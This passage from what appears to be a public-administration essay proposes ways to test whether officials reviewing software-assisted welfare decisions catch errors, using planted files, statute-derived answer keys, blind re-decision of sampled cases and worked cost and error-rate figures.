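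It is fair to tell officials that the agency plants files, without saying which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will focus on spotting the fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training, and the planted files could serve for both testing and training if officials learn soon afterwards what they missed. This feedback would also address a complaint from professionals in the Commission's experiment that they never found out whether they had been right.

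Lawyers who did not design the system should work out the test's correct answers from the statute. If the department behind Robodebt had written the answers from its own business rules, an official could have passed the test by confirming an unlawful debt. The test cases should include errors in the rules as well as in the data, such as a penalty imposed without any finding that the claimant was at fault.

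Discretionary decisions are harder to test because two officials may lawfully reach different answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving software biased a decision requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been, and people may disagree about that, particularly where fairness is concerned. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

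Planted files can still test whether the official considered what the law requires. The agency could plant a file for a jobseeker who missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon. An official might lawfully cancel the payment or continue it, but either way she fails the test if her reasons don't mention the afternoon visit. The agency could also give the same file to several officials and vary the software's recommendation. If most of them follow the recommendation, whether it is to cancel or to continue, they are leaving much of the decision to the software when the law gives it to them.

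### Deciding a sample again

Planted errors show only how officials handle the mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find other mistakes, the agency can have independent officials decide a random sample of real cases again. These officials should not see the software's result or the first official's decision, and should be free to contact the claimant, because the original file may lack the decisive fact.

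Reversed decisions show whether officials are catching errors much more clearly than confirmed refusals do. In the worked example, about 3 per cent of confirmed refusals are wrong when officials review the files, compared with 5 per cent when they reverse decisions at random. In a sample of 400 confirmed refusals, that is about 12 errors against 20, a difference small enough that chance could mask it. Of 50 reversals, about 34 would be right if officials reviewed the files, but only two or three if they reversed at random. An agency should therefore sample both groups, using the reversals to judge its officials and the confirmed refusals to estimate how many people are still wrongly refused.

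Checking reversals also protects public money. Ditz and colleagues warn that attackers may bribe or coerce the people who oversee an AI system, and an official who can turn a refusal into a payment is an obvious target. If the independent officials would have refused most of the claims that one official granted, the agency should investigate.

Independent officials who recheck decisions will make mistakes too. When a disagreement concerns a rule-bound decision, a second official can resolve it by checking the documents. For discretionary decisions, the agency should first measure how often two independent officials disagree. If they disagree on 15 per cent of files, a similar rate of disagreement with the original decisions is not evidence of poor review.

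These tests are not very expensive. If each of 100 planted files takes 20 minutes and deciding each of 450 cases a second time takes an hour, the total is under 500 hours, about a third of one official's year, plus the time to prepare the files. If the sample reveals an error whose cause could affect other cases, such as a payroll feed that reports three months' wages as one, the agency can search for those cases and correct them too, including those of people who never complained.
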